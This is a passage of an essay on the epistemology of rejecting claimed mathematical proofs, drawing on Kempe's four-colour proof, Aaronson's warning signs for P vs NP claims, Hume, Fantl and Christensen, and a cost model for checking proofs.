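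Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also describes the rejection of a sixty-page proof that he sent to a number theory journal in 2026. It claimed to show that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that nearly every attempt on this problem contains one, and that in a paper of that length it tends to be too subtle to spot easily. If so, both p and d were low, and a search that found nothing would have changed very little. Fukui later tried to write the proof in Lean and found the gap himself. At one point the manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares, when it needed to show that their values are never squares, a difference that a tired reader could easily miss forty pages in. For example, the polynomial t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square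 number.

### Long proofs

Suppose that a proof has a thousand steps and that each is right with probability 99.9 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument back to David Hume. They point out that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than about seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. To be 99 percent sure of a thousand-step proof, we would need an error rate of about one per 100,000 steps.

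Estimates of how often mathematicians make mistakes vary a lot. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, searched more than 65,000 papers for errors by computer and reports rates from 3.6 percent of papers in geometric topology to 13.6 percent in a category for history and overviews. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Ralph Boas, who had run the journal *Math Reviews*, thought that proofs were wrong "half the time". If a typical paper had a thousand independent steps, an error rate of 10 percent per paper would mean about one error in every 10,000 steps, and Boas's remark would mean about one in 1,400. Both rates are probably too low for a claimed proof of a famous problem, because someone who reaches a conclusion that many skilled people have missed is more likely than the average author to have made a mistake.

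The figure of 37 percent also assumes that errors in different steps are independent, which they often aren't. If the thousand steps all apply the same lemma, and only the lemma is in doubt, the steps are either all correct or all faulty, and the whole proof is 99.9 percent reliable. An author's errors also tend to cluster. Someone who misunderstands a definition may repeat the mistake on twenty pages, while a more careful author makes none. For a given average number of errors per step, clustering means that fewer proofs contain any errors.

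The arrangement of the steps matters too. A proof whose steps form a single chain fails if any one of them fails. But some proofs reach the same point by two routes, either of which would be enough. Let each step be wrong with probability ε, again independently. Viteri and DeDeo compare a chain of 2k steps, which fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ,

with two separate routes of k steps each, which both fail with probability

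(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)².

With ε = 0.001 and k = 500, the single chain fails 63 percent of the time and the two routes together only 15 percent. With k = 50 the ratio is larger, 9.5 percent against 0.24 percent. The two routes must be separate, though. If both rely on the same doubtful lemma, the second adds no protection against an error in it.

### Kempe's proof and its successors

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, announced a proof in 1879 that stood for eleven years.

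Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours, and took one with as few regions as possible, so that removing any region leaves a map that needs only four. He showed that some region has at most five neighbours, and removed that one. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for it, and the map did not need five colours. The difficulty arises when the neighbours use all four.

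The argument is correct when the removed region has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. The red neighbour and every region that can be reached from it by passing only through red and green regions form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Exchanging red and green throughout this chain leaves the map correctly coloured. If the green neighbour is not in the chain, the exchange turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the removed region. If the green neighbour is in the chain, the chain and the removed region together form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Exchanging blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour then frees blue.

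With five neighbours, one colour occurs twice. In the hardest case the colours are, in order, blue, red, green, yellow and red, and chains connect the blue neighbour to both the green and the yellow one. To remove both reds, Kempe swapped red and yellow in the chain starting at the first red neighbour and, at the same time, red and green in the chain starting at the second. Either swap alone keeps the colouring valid. But the two chains may touch, and if a yellow region in the first borders a green region in the second, both turn red. Dirac, in *Percy John Heawood*, traces the whole defect to one sentence of Kempe's argument and invites readers to look for it before reading on.

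Plenty of capable people had worked on Kempe's proof. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records that William Story read it before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe published two improved versions, and the second led the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait to write two papers on the problem, which contained some clever ideas and several basic errors. Dirac notes that Arthur Cayley, who had asked the London Mathematical Society in 1878 whether anyone had solved the problem, did not raise it again. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the double exchange fails. Kempe reported the error to the Society himself and said that he could not repair it.

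Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, suggests two reasons why nobody had noticed the error. Kempe's paper is almost entirely prose, which makes it hard to check, and its sixteen diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions. None works through the argument on a complicated map. Testing Kempe's method on a few maps might not have exposed the error either. According to Wolfram's *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs*, the method works very well on most networks, including random ones, and fails only on special cases.

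Someone in 1885 might have given a published proof by a pupil of Cayley's an even chance of being right, and assumed that its readers had a 90 percent chance of catching any error. The formula then gives a 91 percent chance that the proof was right. That would have been a reasonable opinion, although the proof was wrong. But if this person had known that nobody seemed to have tried the argument on a difficult map, a 30 percent chance of detection would have been more sensible, and the formula would have given only 59 percent.

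The conclusion was still true, and two later attempts to prove it show how much the structure of a proof matters. Both aimed to find a set of configurations (small groups of regions) such that every map contains at least one, and to show that each is "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest map needing five colours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, tells how Yoshio Shimamoto found in September 1971 that the theorem would follow if one configuration, later known as the horseshoe, was reducible in a certain way. Heinrich Heesch, who had spent decades on the problem, recognized the horseshoe from his list of configurations that were reducible in that way. Shimamoto had it rechecked anyway. The proof failed when a 26-hour computer run showed that the horseshoe did not have the property.

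The proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 needed nearly two thousand configurations. By the arithmetic of long chains, it should have been hopeless. Appel's 13-year-old daughter Laurel checked the 700 pages of details, found about 800 mistakes, and corrected all but 50 herself. According to Haken, quoted in *Kenneth and Laurel Appel, In Memoriam* (2013), her father recomputed those 50 configurations and found that 12 did not work. Haken replaced the 12 with about 20 others, two of which did not work and took another day to fix. The repairs took five days in all. A bad configuration could always be replaced with others, so Appel and Haken in effect had many thousands of proofs, as Wilson puts it. An engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, later found an error that took Haken two weeks to fix. By contrast, the same memorial article mentions a 300-page proof that failed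 because one inequality sign was wrong.

The 800 mistakes that Laurel Appel found are also better evidence for the proof than a report of no mistakes would have been. A search that finds hundreds of wrong numbers has a detection probability well above zero, at least for errors of that kind, whereas a reader who reports no errors may have only skimmed. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case. As Fukui recounts, questions from one of the referees, Nick Katz, exposed a gap in the version that Wiles announced in 1993, and Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. The mathematicians who then accepted the repaired proof knew that its readers could find a subtle error, because Katz's questions had exposed one.

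### Ten readers who overlook the same thing

If ten readers each had an even chance of catching an error, and their chances were independent, all ten would miss it only once in 1,024 times. A proof that had a 1 percent chance of being right before they read it would have a 91 percent chance after all ten found no error.

But suppose that half of all wrong proofs contain an error that any of the ten readers would catch, and the other half contain one that none of them would. Each reader still catches half of all wrong proofs, but the other nine catch nothing that the first missed. The chance that a surviving proof is right stays at 2 percent, no matter how many more such readers check it.

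Real cases fall somewhere between. Suppose half of the wrong proofs contain an obvious error, which each reader has a 90 percent chance of catching, and half contain a subtle one, which each has a 10 percent chance of catching. Even if the readers work separately, the first catches most of the obvious errors, so those that remain are mostly subtle. The first reader catches 50 percent of the wrong proofs, the second catches 18 percent of those the first missed, and the third catches 11 percent of those still left. Together, ten readers catch 83 percent of wrong proofs. If they find no error in a proof that started with a 1 percent chance of being correct, that chance rises to about 5.5 percent, which is well above 2 percent but far below 91 percent.

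Kempe's readers all worked from the same prose and simple diagrams, and they probably expected the theorem to be true. Viteri and DeDeo model how such an expectation can affect people's judgment of the steps: belief in the steps affects belief in the conclusion, and vice versa. They applied the model to networks of claims taken from 48 computer-checked proofs and four texts by human authors. Even with a 1 percent error rate for each inference, the model produced more than 90 percent belief in the final claim of every network, including the one from Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics laid out like Euclid. The model describes how people become confident, and Viteri and DeDeo stress that it can produce false beliefs as well as true ones. If readers accept a step partly because they accept the theorem, their agreement about the step is not a separate check.

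Readers also rely on one another. *Desperately seeking mathematical truth* says that when a proof is deep and difficult and nobody has time to work through it in detail, "we rely on the judgments of the bosses in the field." So a hundred people may believe a proof because the same three experts do. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading algebraic geometer, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. According to Fukui, he concluded that such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

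Using a result also doesn't amount to checking it. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* mentions a theorem published in 1937, generalized by Gustave Choquet in 1944, and refuted by R. H. Bing's counterexample in 1948. The article also describes a physics prediction that disagreed with experiment because of an arithmetic error in calculations that were less independent than people had believed. Knot tables from 1885 contained duplicate entries that nobody noticed until 1974.

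A reader who works differently from the others therefore counts for more than another reader of the same kind. Heawood looked for a map on which Kempe's argument would fail. Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found the same error in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper, so a fresh reader could find it. Similarly, ten reviews of a manuscript by one language model count for much less than ten independent searches, because the copies have the same training and are likely to miss the same things.

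### Warning signs

A reader can find evidence against a proof in its text without searching line by line for an error. Aaronson published a list of ten signs in 2008 and a list of eight in August 2010, all features that wrong proofs have more often than right ones. They count against the proof as a whole, and most do not point to a faulty step.

The first sign on the 2010 list is the most mathematical. A satisfiability problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets them all. If each condition involves up to three variables, the problem is called 3SAT, and a proof that no fast algorithm solves it would show that P ≠ NP. If each involves at most two, it is called 2SAT, and fast algorithms exist. Aaronson therefore asks why a claimed proof that 3SAT is hard does not also show that 2SAT is hard. He was "pretty sure" that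 this question had refuted every attempt he had seen. A commenter on the 2008 post recalled asking one author about it. The author replied that the crucial lemma was false for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That reasoning is backwards, because the lemma was supposed to show that 3SAT has no fast algorithm.

If a reader can show that the argument would also work for 2SAT, the proof is refuted, as Gasarch's Eulerian cycles refuted the one he received. It is only a sign of an error if the author has no good explanation of why the argument fails for 2SAT. Other signs on the list are similar. P ≠ NP would imply many weaker statements that nobody has proved either, and Aaronson asks why the manuscript does not prove any of them along the way. It would also imply versions of several known lower bounds, so he asks where in the proof those are.

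Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of wrong proofs and 10 percent of right ones show a warning sign such as proving no weaker result on the way. Of 10,000 claimed proofs, of which 1 percent are right, 7,920 wrong proofs and 10 right ones then show the sign. A manuscript that shows it has 10 chances in 7,930 of being right, or about 1 in 800. The manuscripts without the sign include 1,980 wrong proofs and 90 right ones, so its absence raises the chance of being right from 1 percent to about 4 percent. Checking for the sign is therefore like a quick search for errors that detects 80 percent of wrong proofs but also flags 10 percent of right ones. As with readers, one should not treat several signs as independent, because an author who gives no coherent overview of the argument probably also fails to explain how it gets past the obstacles that stopped earlier attempts.

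Some signs that a proof is wrong seem unfair. One listed in 2010 was heavy use of descriptive complexity, a field that classifies problems by the logical language needed to express them. Aaronson had guessed that Vinay Deolalikar's proof went wrong in applying results from this field, and he was "almost embarrassed" at how little understanding the guess required. Neil Immerman, an expert in the field, then found critical flaws in that part of the paper. The logician Albert Atserias objected that experts find the subtleties trivial and that other people's bogus proofs shouldn't count against a subject. Aaronson agreed that the sign was unfair, as profiling airline passengers is, but maintained that alongside other signs it made the odds look poor. Both seem right, because a sign can be informative about manuscripts in general and still be unfair to an expert who wrote one of them.

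Aaronson tells readers not to worry about the author's credentials, partly for ethical reasons and partly because mathematicians who did worry about them have made "catastrophic mistakes". He may have had in mind cases like Heegner, the radio engineer. Credentials are still evidence, so a good reputation raises p. But if Voevodsky was right, it also lowers d, because readers check trusted authors less.

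### When anyone can typeset a proof

The first sign on the 2008 list was that the paper was not written in TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. Aaronson reckoned, half in jest, that this sign alone caught at least 60 percent of wrong breakthroughs. He knew of a few exceptions, including the physicists David Deutsch and Lov Grover, and the first commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes. If we take his figure at face value and ignore the exceptions, this one-second check raises the chance that a manuscript in TeX is right from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent.

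The test worked because people who had learned TeX had usually also spent time around mathematicians. A language model can now convert any text to TeX in seconds. If the test catches only 5 percent of wrong proofs today (another illustrative figure), passing it raises the chance that a proof is correct from 1 percent to 1.05 percent. Several other signs have the same weakness, because a model can also remove the talk of philosophical implications, cite earlier work, arrange the argument into lemmas and theorems, and write a confident paragraph on how the proof avoids the known obstacles. A layout in lemmas no longer shows that the author knows how to write a proof, but it is still useful because, as Aaronson says, it makes bugs much faster to find.

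The 2SAT question and the missing weaker results are more reliable tests, since a model cannot answer them by improving the presentation. Aaronson's *The "JVG algorithm" is crap* (March 2026) discussed a paper whose three authors had named a factoring algorithm after themselves. The algorithm was supposed to greatly improve on Shor's algorithm, the standard method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, and news stories suggested that a fairly small quantum computer could use it to break a common form of encryption. It would calculate a long list of powers on an ordinary computer and load them into the quantum one. But the list is exponentially long, so making it and loading it both take exponential time. The method can look good on tiny numbers but is hopeless on large ones, and better presentation would not have changed that.

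For readers who know nothing about quantum algorithms, Aaronson offered two other signs. The paper had appeared on a little-known preprint site, and clickbait sites had repeated the claim while reputable science news outlets ignored it. These signs are harder to fake than good typesetting, but they can mislead too. Alison Miller, a commenter, pointed out that French academics have to post their work on a national archive called HAL, and that a rule change at arXiv, the main preprint server, had led some pure mathematicians to look for alternatives, so a real breakthrough might soon appear somewhere unusual. Silence from good journalists is informative only if they would have asked someone competent about the claim, and if they all ask the same few experts, the silence of ten newspapers may reflect a single opinion.

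## Can one reasonably disbelieve an argument whose every step looks right?

Base rates and warning signs let a reader reject a claimed proof without following it. It is harder to see how someone can follow a proof line by line, find every line convincing, and still reject it. Take two numbers a and b that both equal 1. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b². Both sides factor:

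(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).

Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, or 2 = 1, and subtracting 1 from each side gives 1 = 0.

A pupil who cannot find the mistake should still not believe that 1 equals 0. (The cancelling step is wrong because it divides by a − b, which is zero.) But the pupil then seems to accept three claims that cannot all be true: every step is correct, the conclusion is true if every step is correct, and the conclusion is false.

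A complexity theorist who finds no error in a claimed proof that P ≠ NP differs from the pupil, because the theorist probably believes the conclusion. For the theorist, the conflicting claims are that every step is correct, that a text with only correct steps is a proof, and that this text is not a proof. Philosophers have written mostly about the pupil's position, and not all of their answers work for the theorist.

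### Being surer of the conclusion than of the steps

The philosopher G. E. Moore held that he was more certain he had a hand than of any premise a sceptic could use to show that he didn't know it. David Lewis later called such things Moorean facts, meaning things we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against them. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, used the idea to ask when someone may refuse to be swayed by an argument in which they can find no flaw, and when the refusal is mere dogmatism.

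Probabilities show what the Moorean reply commits one to. If the steps s₁, …, sₙ together entail the conclusion C, at least one of them is wrong whenever C is false. The doubts about the separate steps therefore have to add up to at least the doubt about C:

Pr(not s₁) + … + Pr(not sₙ) ≥ Pr(not C).

Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that C is false, and faces a five-step argument for C, must therefore give at least one step a chance of about 20 percent or more of being wrong, however right it looks. With five hundred steps, a doubt of 0.2 percent about each is enough. The Moorean reply can therefore rest on small doubts when the argument is long, but it requires substantial doubt about at least one step when the argument is short. A person who rejects a five-step argument cannot also claim to be 99 percent sure of every step.

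Kelly argues that a reader who finds no flaw in an argument should ask why they found none. If the best explanation is the reader's "own cognitive limitations", they should not change their mind. Kelly calls this an unusually modest kind of dogmatism, since it rests on a low opinion of one's own ability to find flaws.

But this reply depends on how well founded the reader's confidence is. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes the Moorean idea that common-sense propositions are more plausible than the philosophical claims that conflict with them. Experts in mathematics also misjudge conclusions, and most of them were wrong about a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Kuperberg posed in 2007. A reader who was 95 percent sure of the wrong answer had good reason to doubt the proof at first, but less as more people checked it.

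### Readers who should expect to be fooled

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Jeremy Fantl goes further than Kelly, arguing that someone can know that an "apparently flawless" argument is misleading, even on a controversial subject. An argument is apparently flawless to people who have spent significant time on it, find each step compelling and cannot expose a flaw. Similarly, a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but still knows that he committed the murder.

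His reasoning is Bayesian. Let M be the claim that an argument is misleading and F the fact that a particular reader finds it apparently flawless. Then

Pr(M | F) = Pr(F | M) × Pr(M) ÷ Pr(F).

Finding an argument flawless should change a reader's confidence little if the reader would probably have found it flawless even if it were misleading. Suppose a layperson and an expert are each 99 percent sure that an argument is misleading, and each would find 90 percent of sound arguments of its kind flawless. The layperson would also find 80 percent of the misleading ones flawless, while the expert would find only 5 percent of them flawless. If both find this argument flawless, the layperson's confidence that it is misleading should fall only to 98.9 percent, and the expert's to about 85 percent.

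Fantl concludes that knowledge can often survive an argument that uses methods the reader lacks the training to judge, if the knowledge rests on evidence the reader can judge. Someone who knows little statistics may find no flaw in a meta-analysis that supports psychic phenomena and still know that there are none. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge. Fantl's view also seems to reward people for not learning statistics. Fantl answers that experts find far fewer misleading arguments flawless, and that amateurs may find it harder to acquire the knowledge.

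Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives similar advice based on his own experience. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world. The rebuttals then convinced him, as did the replies to them. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad in ancient history. If false arguments sound just as good to someone as true ones, Pr(F | M) equals Pr(F), and being persuaded is no evidence. Alexander therefore refuses to let arguments move him away from expert opinion on such subjects. He also mentions the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end fairly soon. He had never heard a coherent refutation of it or met anyone who fully lived by it.

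Alexander's policy suits people who can leave the judging to others. If everyone followed it, no surprising result would ever be accepted. The policy also doesn't justify believing that a manuscript is wrong. Being unable to tell good proofs from bad is only a reason to ignore one's own reaction to the manuscript, so that belief needs other evidence, such as the record of earlier claims.

Fantl discusses a student in a first course in advanced mathematics who understands the rules of inference but has had little practice with them. The student should not put much weight on finding a proof convincing, but can know from the professor and the textbook that the theorem is true. A layperson who finds an unreviewed manuscript on P versus NP convincing should not put much weight on that either, and has no professor to rely on.

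Fantl acknowledges that none of this covers the proof that 1 = 0, which uses only elementary algebra that most of its readers know well. It also does not cover a great mathematician who cannot find the error in an ingenious new argument that 1 = 0. The readers and the mathematician should both go on disbelieving the conclusion, but explaining why requires the Moorean reply.

### Counting one's own mistakes

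Even experts make mistakes, which gives them a reason to doubt a proof whatever its conclusion. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume observed that the rules of a demonstrative science are certain, but people make mistakes when applying them. He argued that anyone who works through a demonstration should also consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, and that "all knowledge degenerates into probability" as a result. Hume noticed that mathematicians do not fully trust a new proof. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, grows more when friends approve, and is greatest once the scholarly world agrees.

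Hume carried the thought much further. The estimate of one's own reliability may itself be mistaken, and so may the estimate of that estimate. He thought each new doubt must take away some of the original belief, until nothing was left. The philosopher David Stove, whom *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes, called this argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Its conclusion does not follow. If the first doubt removes a quarter of the original belief, the next an eighth, the next a sixteenth and so on, the total removed never exceeds a half. Besides, someone who is unsure how reliable they are may be more reliable than they think.

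Hume wrote that a person can find no error in the argument and still go on believing as usual, so he was in the pupil's position with his own reasoning. He explained this by human nature, saying that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought, but he did not offer it as a justification. He disapproved of people who rejected all the sceptics' arguments without examining them. The Moorean reply would have given him a reason to disbelieve the argument's conclusion before he had found the bad step.

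The first part of Hume's argument does not need the regress, and it has a modern successor in the idea of higher-order evidence, which Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes as evidence that bears on how reliable someone's thinking about a topic is. Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) points out that a new weather forecast may change what one should believe about tomorrow without suggesting that one had reasoned badly. Learning that one is exhausted, unlike most evidence, does suggest this.

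Fantl retells an example of Christensen's in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that the experimenters had secretly given them a drug that makes 80 percent of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong. This person happens to be immune, and their answer is right. The facts of the puzzle entail the answer, and no further evidence can change that. Christensen still thinks the person's confidence should drop dramatically.

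For someone who has just proved a famous conjecture, the record of earlier failures is like being told they have taken a drug that impairs reasoning. Heegner's proof was essentially correct, but in 1952 neither he nor his readers could take that for granted. A reader who follows every step of a correct proof and still doubts it fails to believe something that follows from what they accept. Christensen holds that the most rational response to evidence that one may have reasoned badly sometimes violates an epistemic ideal, so it can be rational to dismiss a correct proof.

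Roger White objects that this undervalues the immune person's competent deduction. As Fantl notes, the objection has little force for readers without the training to judge an argument, because their deductions are not competent. It has more force for a specialist who has checked every line of a manuscript. The specialist's work should carry some weight, even if the list of past failures does too.

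Another objection is that if readers must distrust their judgment of the steps, perhaps they should equally distrust their reasons for rejecting the proof. Fantl replies that people judge some kinds of evidence better than others. It takes less skill to see that a hundred attempts on a problem have failed to win acceptance than to find a subtle error on page forty of the next attempt.

### The author who expects an error

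In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagined an author who believes each statement in a new book but has found mistakes in all of their earlier books. The author reasonably writes in the preface that the book must contain an error, and so believes each statement while also believing that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems justified.

The usual reply is that small doubts about many statements add up, as they do in a long proof, so one can be justified in believing each statement but not in believing them all together. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concluded that the rule for joining separate conclusions into one is unreliable when the reasoning is uncertain, and that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

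This fits the theorist well, who believes each of several hundred lines but also believes that one of them is wrong. The theorist's three claims no longer contradict each other if we read "every step is correct" as a separate opinion about each step. The contradiction is harder to resolve for the pupil, whose proof has only a handful of steps.

But one bad step can invalidate a whole proof, while a history book with one wrong date can still be good. The preface argument also gives us reason to expect only that there is some error, and most errors in mathematics are slips that a competent reader can repair. Appel and Haken could have admitted in a preface that their 700 pages contained mistakes, and been right about both the mistakes and the theorem. To reject a long proof, one needs a reason to expect an error that nobody can repair. A long record of irreparable failures on the same problem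 may be such a reason, but length alone is not.

### Ignoring all counter-evidence

If people may disbelieve arguments they cannot fault, perhaps they may also ignore any evidence they dislike. Gilbert Harman published a paradox that raises this worry, and credited it to Saul Kripke. Suppose you know that Tom stole a book. Then any evidence that he didn't is misleading, since it supports a false conclusion. You can work this out before any such evidence arrives, so it seems you may decide now to disregard whatever anyone later says in Tom's defence.

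Harman's solution is that knowledge can be lost. Today you know that Tom stole the book, so you know that any evidence against this would be misleading. But if three witnesses then place him in another city, you may no longer know that he stole it. If so, you also no longer know that their testimony is misleading, and you cannot dismiss it on that ground.

Fantl accepts this, but argues that knowledge usually survives evidence one should have expected anyway. He imagines a patient whose surgeon has diagnosed a broken wrist bone. The patient then sees the X-ray in the company doctor's office, with a note reading "No visible fracture." This is surprising if the bone is broken, so the patient no longer knows that it is. But if the patient knew beforehand that the company doctor would produce such evidence whether or not the bone was broken, the note should make little difference.

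A new manuscript claiming that P ≠ NP is almost no evidence that someone has solved the problem, because experts expect several such manuscripts a year whether or not anyone has. They also expect its author to report that nobody has found an error, since hardly anybody has looked, so the report adds little. But a specialist who expected to find the flaw within a morning, and is still looking two weeks later, should become less confident that the proof fails.

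Enough contrary evidence can overturn any belief short of certainty. Someone who puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 against a proof, and then gets five independent pieces of evidence that are each ten times likelier if the proof is right, should end up at 10 to 1 in its favour. The mistake in the paradox is to treat today's odds as a reason not to update them on later evidence.

Fantl's conclusion in the second half of his book is more dogmatic. He argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you should normally be unwilling to let it reduce your confidence. This does not cover rejections that rest on a base rate, because a base rate does not give you that knowledge. Most philosophers deny that the holder of a lottery ticket knows before the draw that it will lose, even at a million to one. The holder can believe it, and would be foolish to spend the prize, but should still check the numbers.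 Similarly, a theorist who goes only by the record of past claims can reasonably believe that a new proof fails, but does not know it, and so has no right to be closed-minded about what other readers find.

### Proofs that should convince by themselves

A different objection comes from mathematical practice. In a 2009 paper on probabilistic proofs, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert should become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to trust the author.

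Mathematicians reject some very reliable arguments as proofs because accepting them requires trusting the author. One test for prime numbers picks numbers at random and uses each to look for a sign that the number being tested is composite. A composite number has less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of passing fifty rounds, so the test is far more reliable than an ordinary long proof. But a reader who sees the fifty numbers in print has to trust that the author chose them at random and did not pick fifty that showed no such sign, whereas an ordinary proof doesn't depend on the author's honesty.

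If mathematics works like this, a proof is supposed to be judged by its text alone, so an expert who rejects one because of who wrote it, or because similar proofs have failed, seems to be breaking the rules.

The objection does not apply to most cases in which someone rejects a proof without finding its error. Transferability concerns whether experts are convinced when they consider each step, and a theorist who spends ten minutes on a manuscript has not done that. It also concerns only experts, so it does not count against Alexander's refusal to be argued into things. Finally, transferability is a standard for what authors should offer, so a proof can meet it even if a tired reader is not convinced, just as a sum can be correct even if the merchant adds it up again.

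It does have force against a specialist who has read the whole proof, understood it and found every step compelling. If that reader still says "it must be wrong somewhere", the author can fairly ask what more a proof could do. Fantl's calculation supports the author, since an expert's failure to find a flaw is strong evidence. Hume's remark about friends and applause supports the specialist a little, because even a careful reader gains confidence when others agree. The specialist can reasonably withhold belief until two or three colleagues have read the proof as carefully. To disbelieve it outright, the specialist would need a further reason, such as an equally good argument that no proof of this kind can work.

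### A proof of something one already believes

The Moorean reply works against a claimed proof that P = NP, because anyone who believes that P ≠ NP has to believe that some step fails. It gives no reason to reject a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, because someone who is 97 percent sure of that conclusion can infer only that the proof has at most a 97 percent chance of being right. Most mathematicians were in this position with Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it, since they believed the theorem and doubted only the claimed proofs.

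The reply can still be rescued if the steps would establish something else that the reader firmly disbelieves. Suppose that a twelve-page manuscript uses only the circuit techniques of the 1980s. If every step is right, then P ≠ NP has a twelve-page proof by those techniques. Call this E. The steps entail E as surely as they entail the theorem, so

Pr(every step is right) ≤ Pr(E),

and a theorist who thinks P ≠ NP very likely may think E very unlikely. Aaronson's odds of 10,000 to 1 against Blum were about something like E. Where the same argument would also prove a known falsehood, as Blum's would have for Tardos's function, the theorist can be as confident as the pupil who knows that 1 is not 0. But a manuscript that uses genuinely new methods may imply nothing else that the theorist disbelieves, and then the Moorean reply has nothing to work with.

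The arguments from human error need no such rescue, because they concern the steps and the people who judge them. Hume's point about fallible reasoners applies whether or not the conclusion is true, and so do the cases of Makinson's author and Christensen's drugged puzzle-solver. Together with a record of irreparable failures, these arguments are the best support for a theorist who believes the theorem and rejects the proof. Fantl's calculation also applies to this theorist if M stands for "this text is not a correct proof" instead of "the conclusion is false".

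A theorist who already believes the theorem even has a reason to be more suspicious of finding no flaw in its proof. Fantl notes that people may tend to find an argument flawless when it supports what they already think, and that they find imaginary flaws in arguments against it. A reader who expects P ≠ NP may therefore miss a weak step that would have stood out in a proof of the opposite. This raises Pr(F | M) in Fantl's formula, so finding no flaw after a careful reading should move the reader less. Kempe's readers should have read his proof as critically as they would have read an argument that some map needs five colours.

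## When is the search for an error worth its cost?

Reading Kempe's proof as critically as it deserved would have taken time, and a theorist who receives a manuscript every month cannot read them all that way. Fortnow used to get twelve a year. At 40 hours each, they would take 480 hours, about a quarter of a working year. Base rates and warning signs help the theorist decide what to believe about a manuscript, but whether to look for its error also depends on how much work the search would take and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

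Suppose a reader can dismiss a proof, examine it and accept it if no error turns up, or accept it unread. Let p be the chance that the proof is right, and count every loss in hours of experts' time. A false dismissal loses V hours, so dismissing has an expected loss of pV. Accepting a false proof loses F hours, so accepting unread has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Examining costs c hours whatever happens, and the reader still accepts a wrong proof if the search misses its error. With a detection probability of d, the expected loss is

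c + (1 − p)(1 − d)F.

The following losses, in hours, assume that V and F are both 1,000, that c is 40 and that d is 90 percent.

| Chance that the proof is right | Dismiss | Examine | Accept unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 139 | 990 |
| 10% | 100 | 130 | 900 |
| 50% | 500 | 90 | 500 |
| 98% | 980 | 42 | 20 |

Dismissing and examining are equally good when pV = c + (1 − p)(1 − d)F, which gives

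p = (c + (1 − d)F) / (V + (1 − d)F) = 140/1,100 ≈ 12.7%.

Examining and accepting unread are equally good when

p = 1 − c/(dF) = 1 − 40/900 ≈ 95.6%.

So the reader should dismiss a proof whose chance is below 12.7 percent, accept one above 95.6 percent, and examine anything in between.

The lower threshold would still be 9.1 percent if the search took no time. A proof that starts below that is more likely to be wrong than right even after a search finds no error, and since both mistakes are equally bad here, the reader should dismiss it anyway. If a proof starts with a 1 percent chance of being correct, a fruitless search raises that chance only to about 9 percent, so the 40 hours could not change the verdict.

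A search that takes less effort and is more reliable widens the range of claims worth examining. With c = 1 and d = 99 percent, the lower threshold falls to 11/1,010, or about 1.1 percent, and the upper one rises to 99.9 percent. Nearly every claim with a realistic chance of being correct is then worth examining. Computers that check proofs have made such searches possible in some cases. A manuscript with one chance in 2,000 of being correct would still fall below the lower threshold.

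The model allows only one search, but most readers work in stages. Suppose a reader can identify 80 percent of wrong proofs in one hour, and spends another 40 hours only on the proofs that pass. If 1 percent of proofs are right, about 21 percent pass the first check, and the average time per proof falls from 40 hours to about 9. The model also requires a verdict, although a reader can withhold belief, and it assumes that a reader learns nothing from a wrong proof. Finally, it adds up the hours as if one person bore them all, but the reader spends the time searching, while the author and the rest of the field bear the harm of a false dismissal.

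### What a careful reading costs

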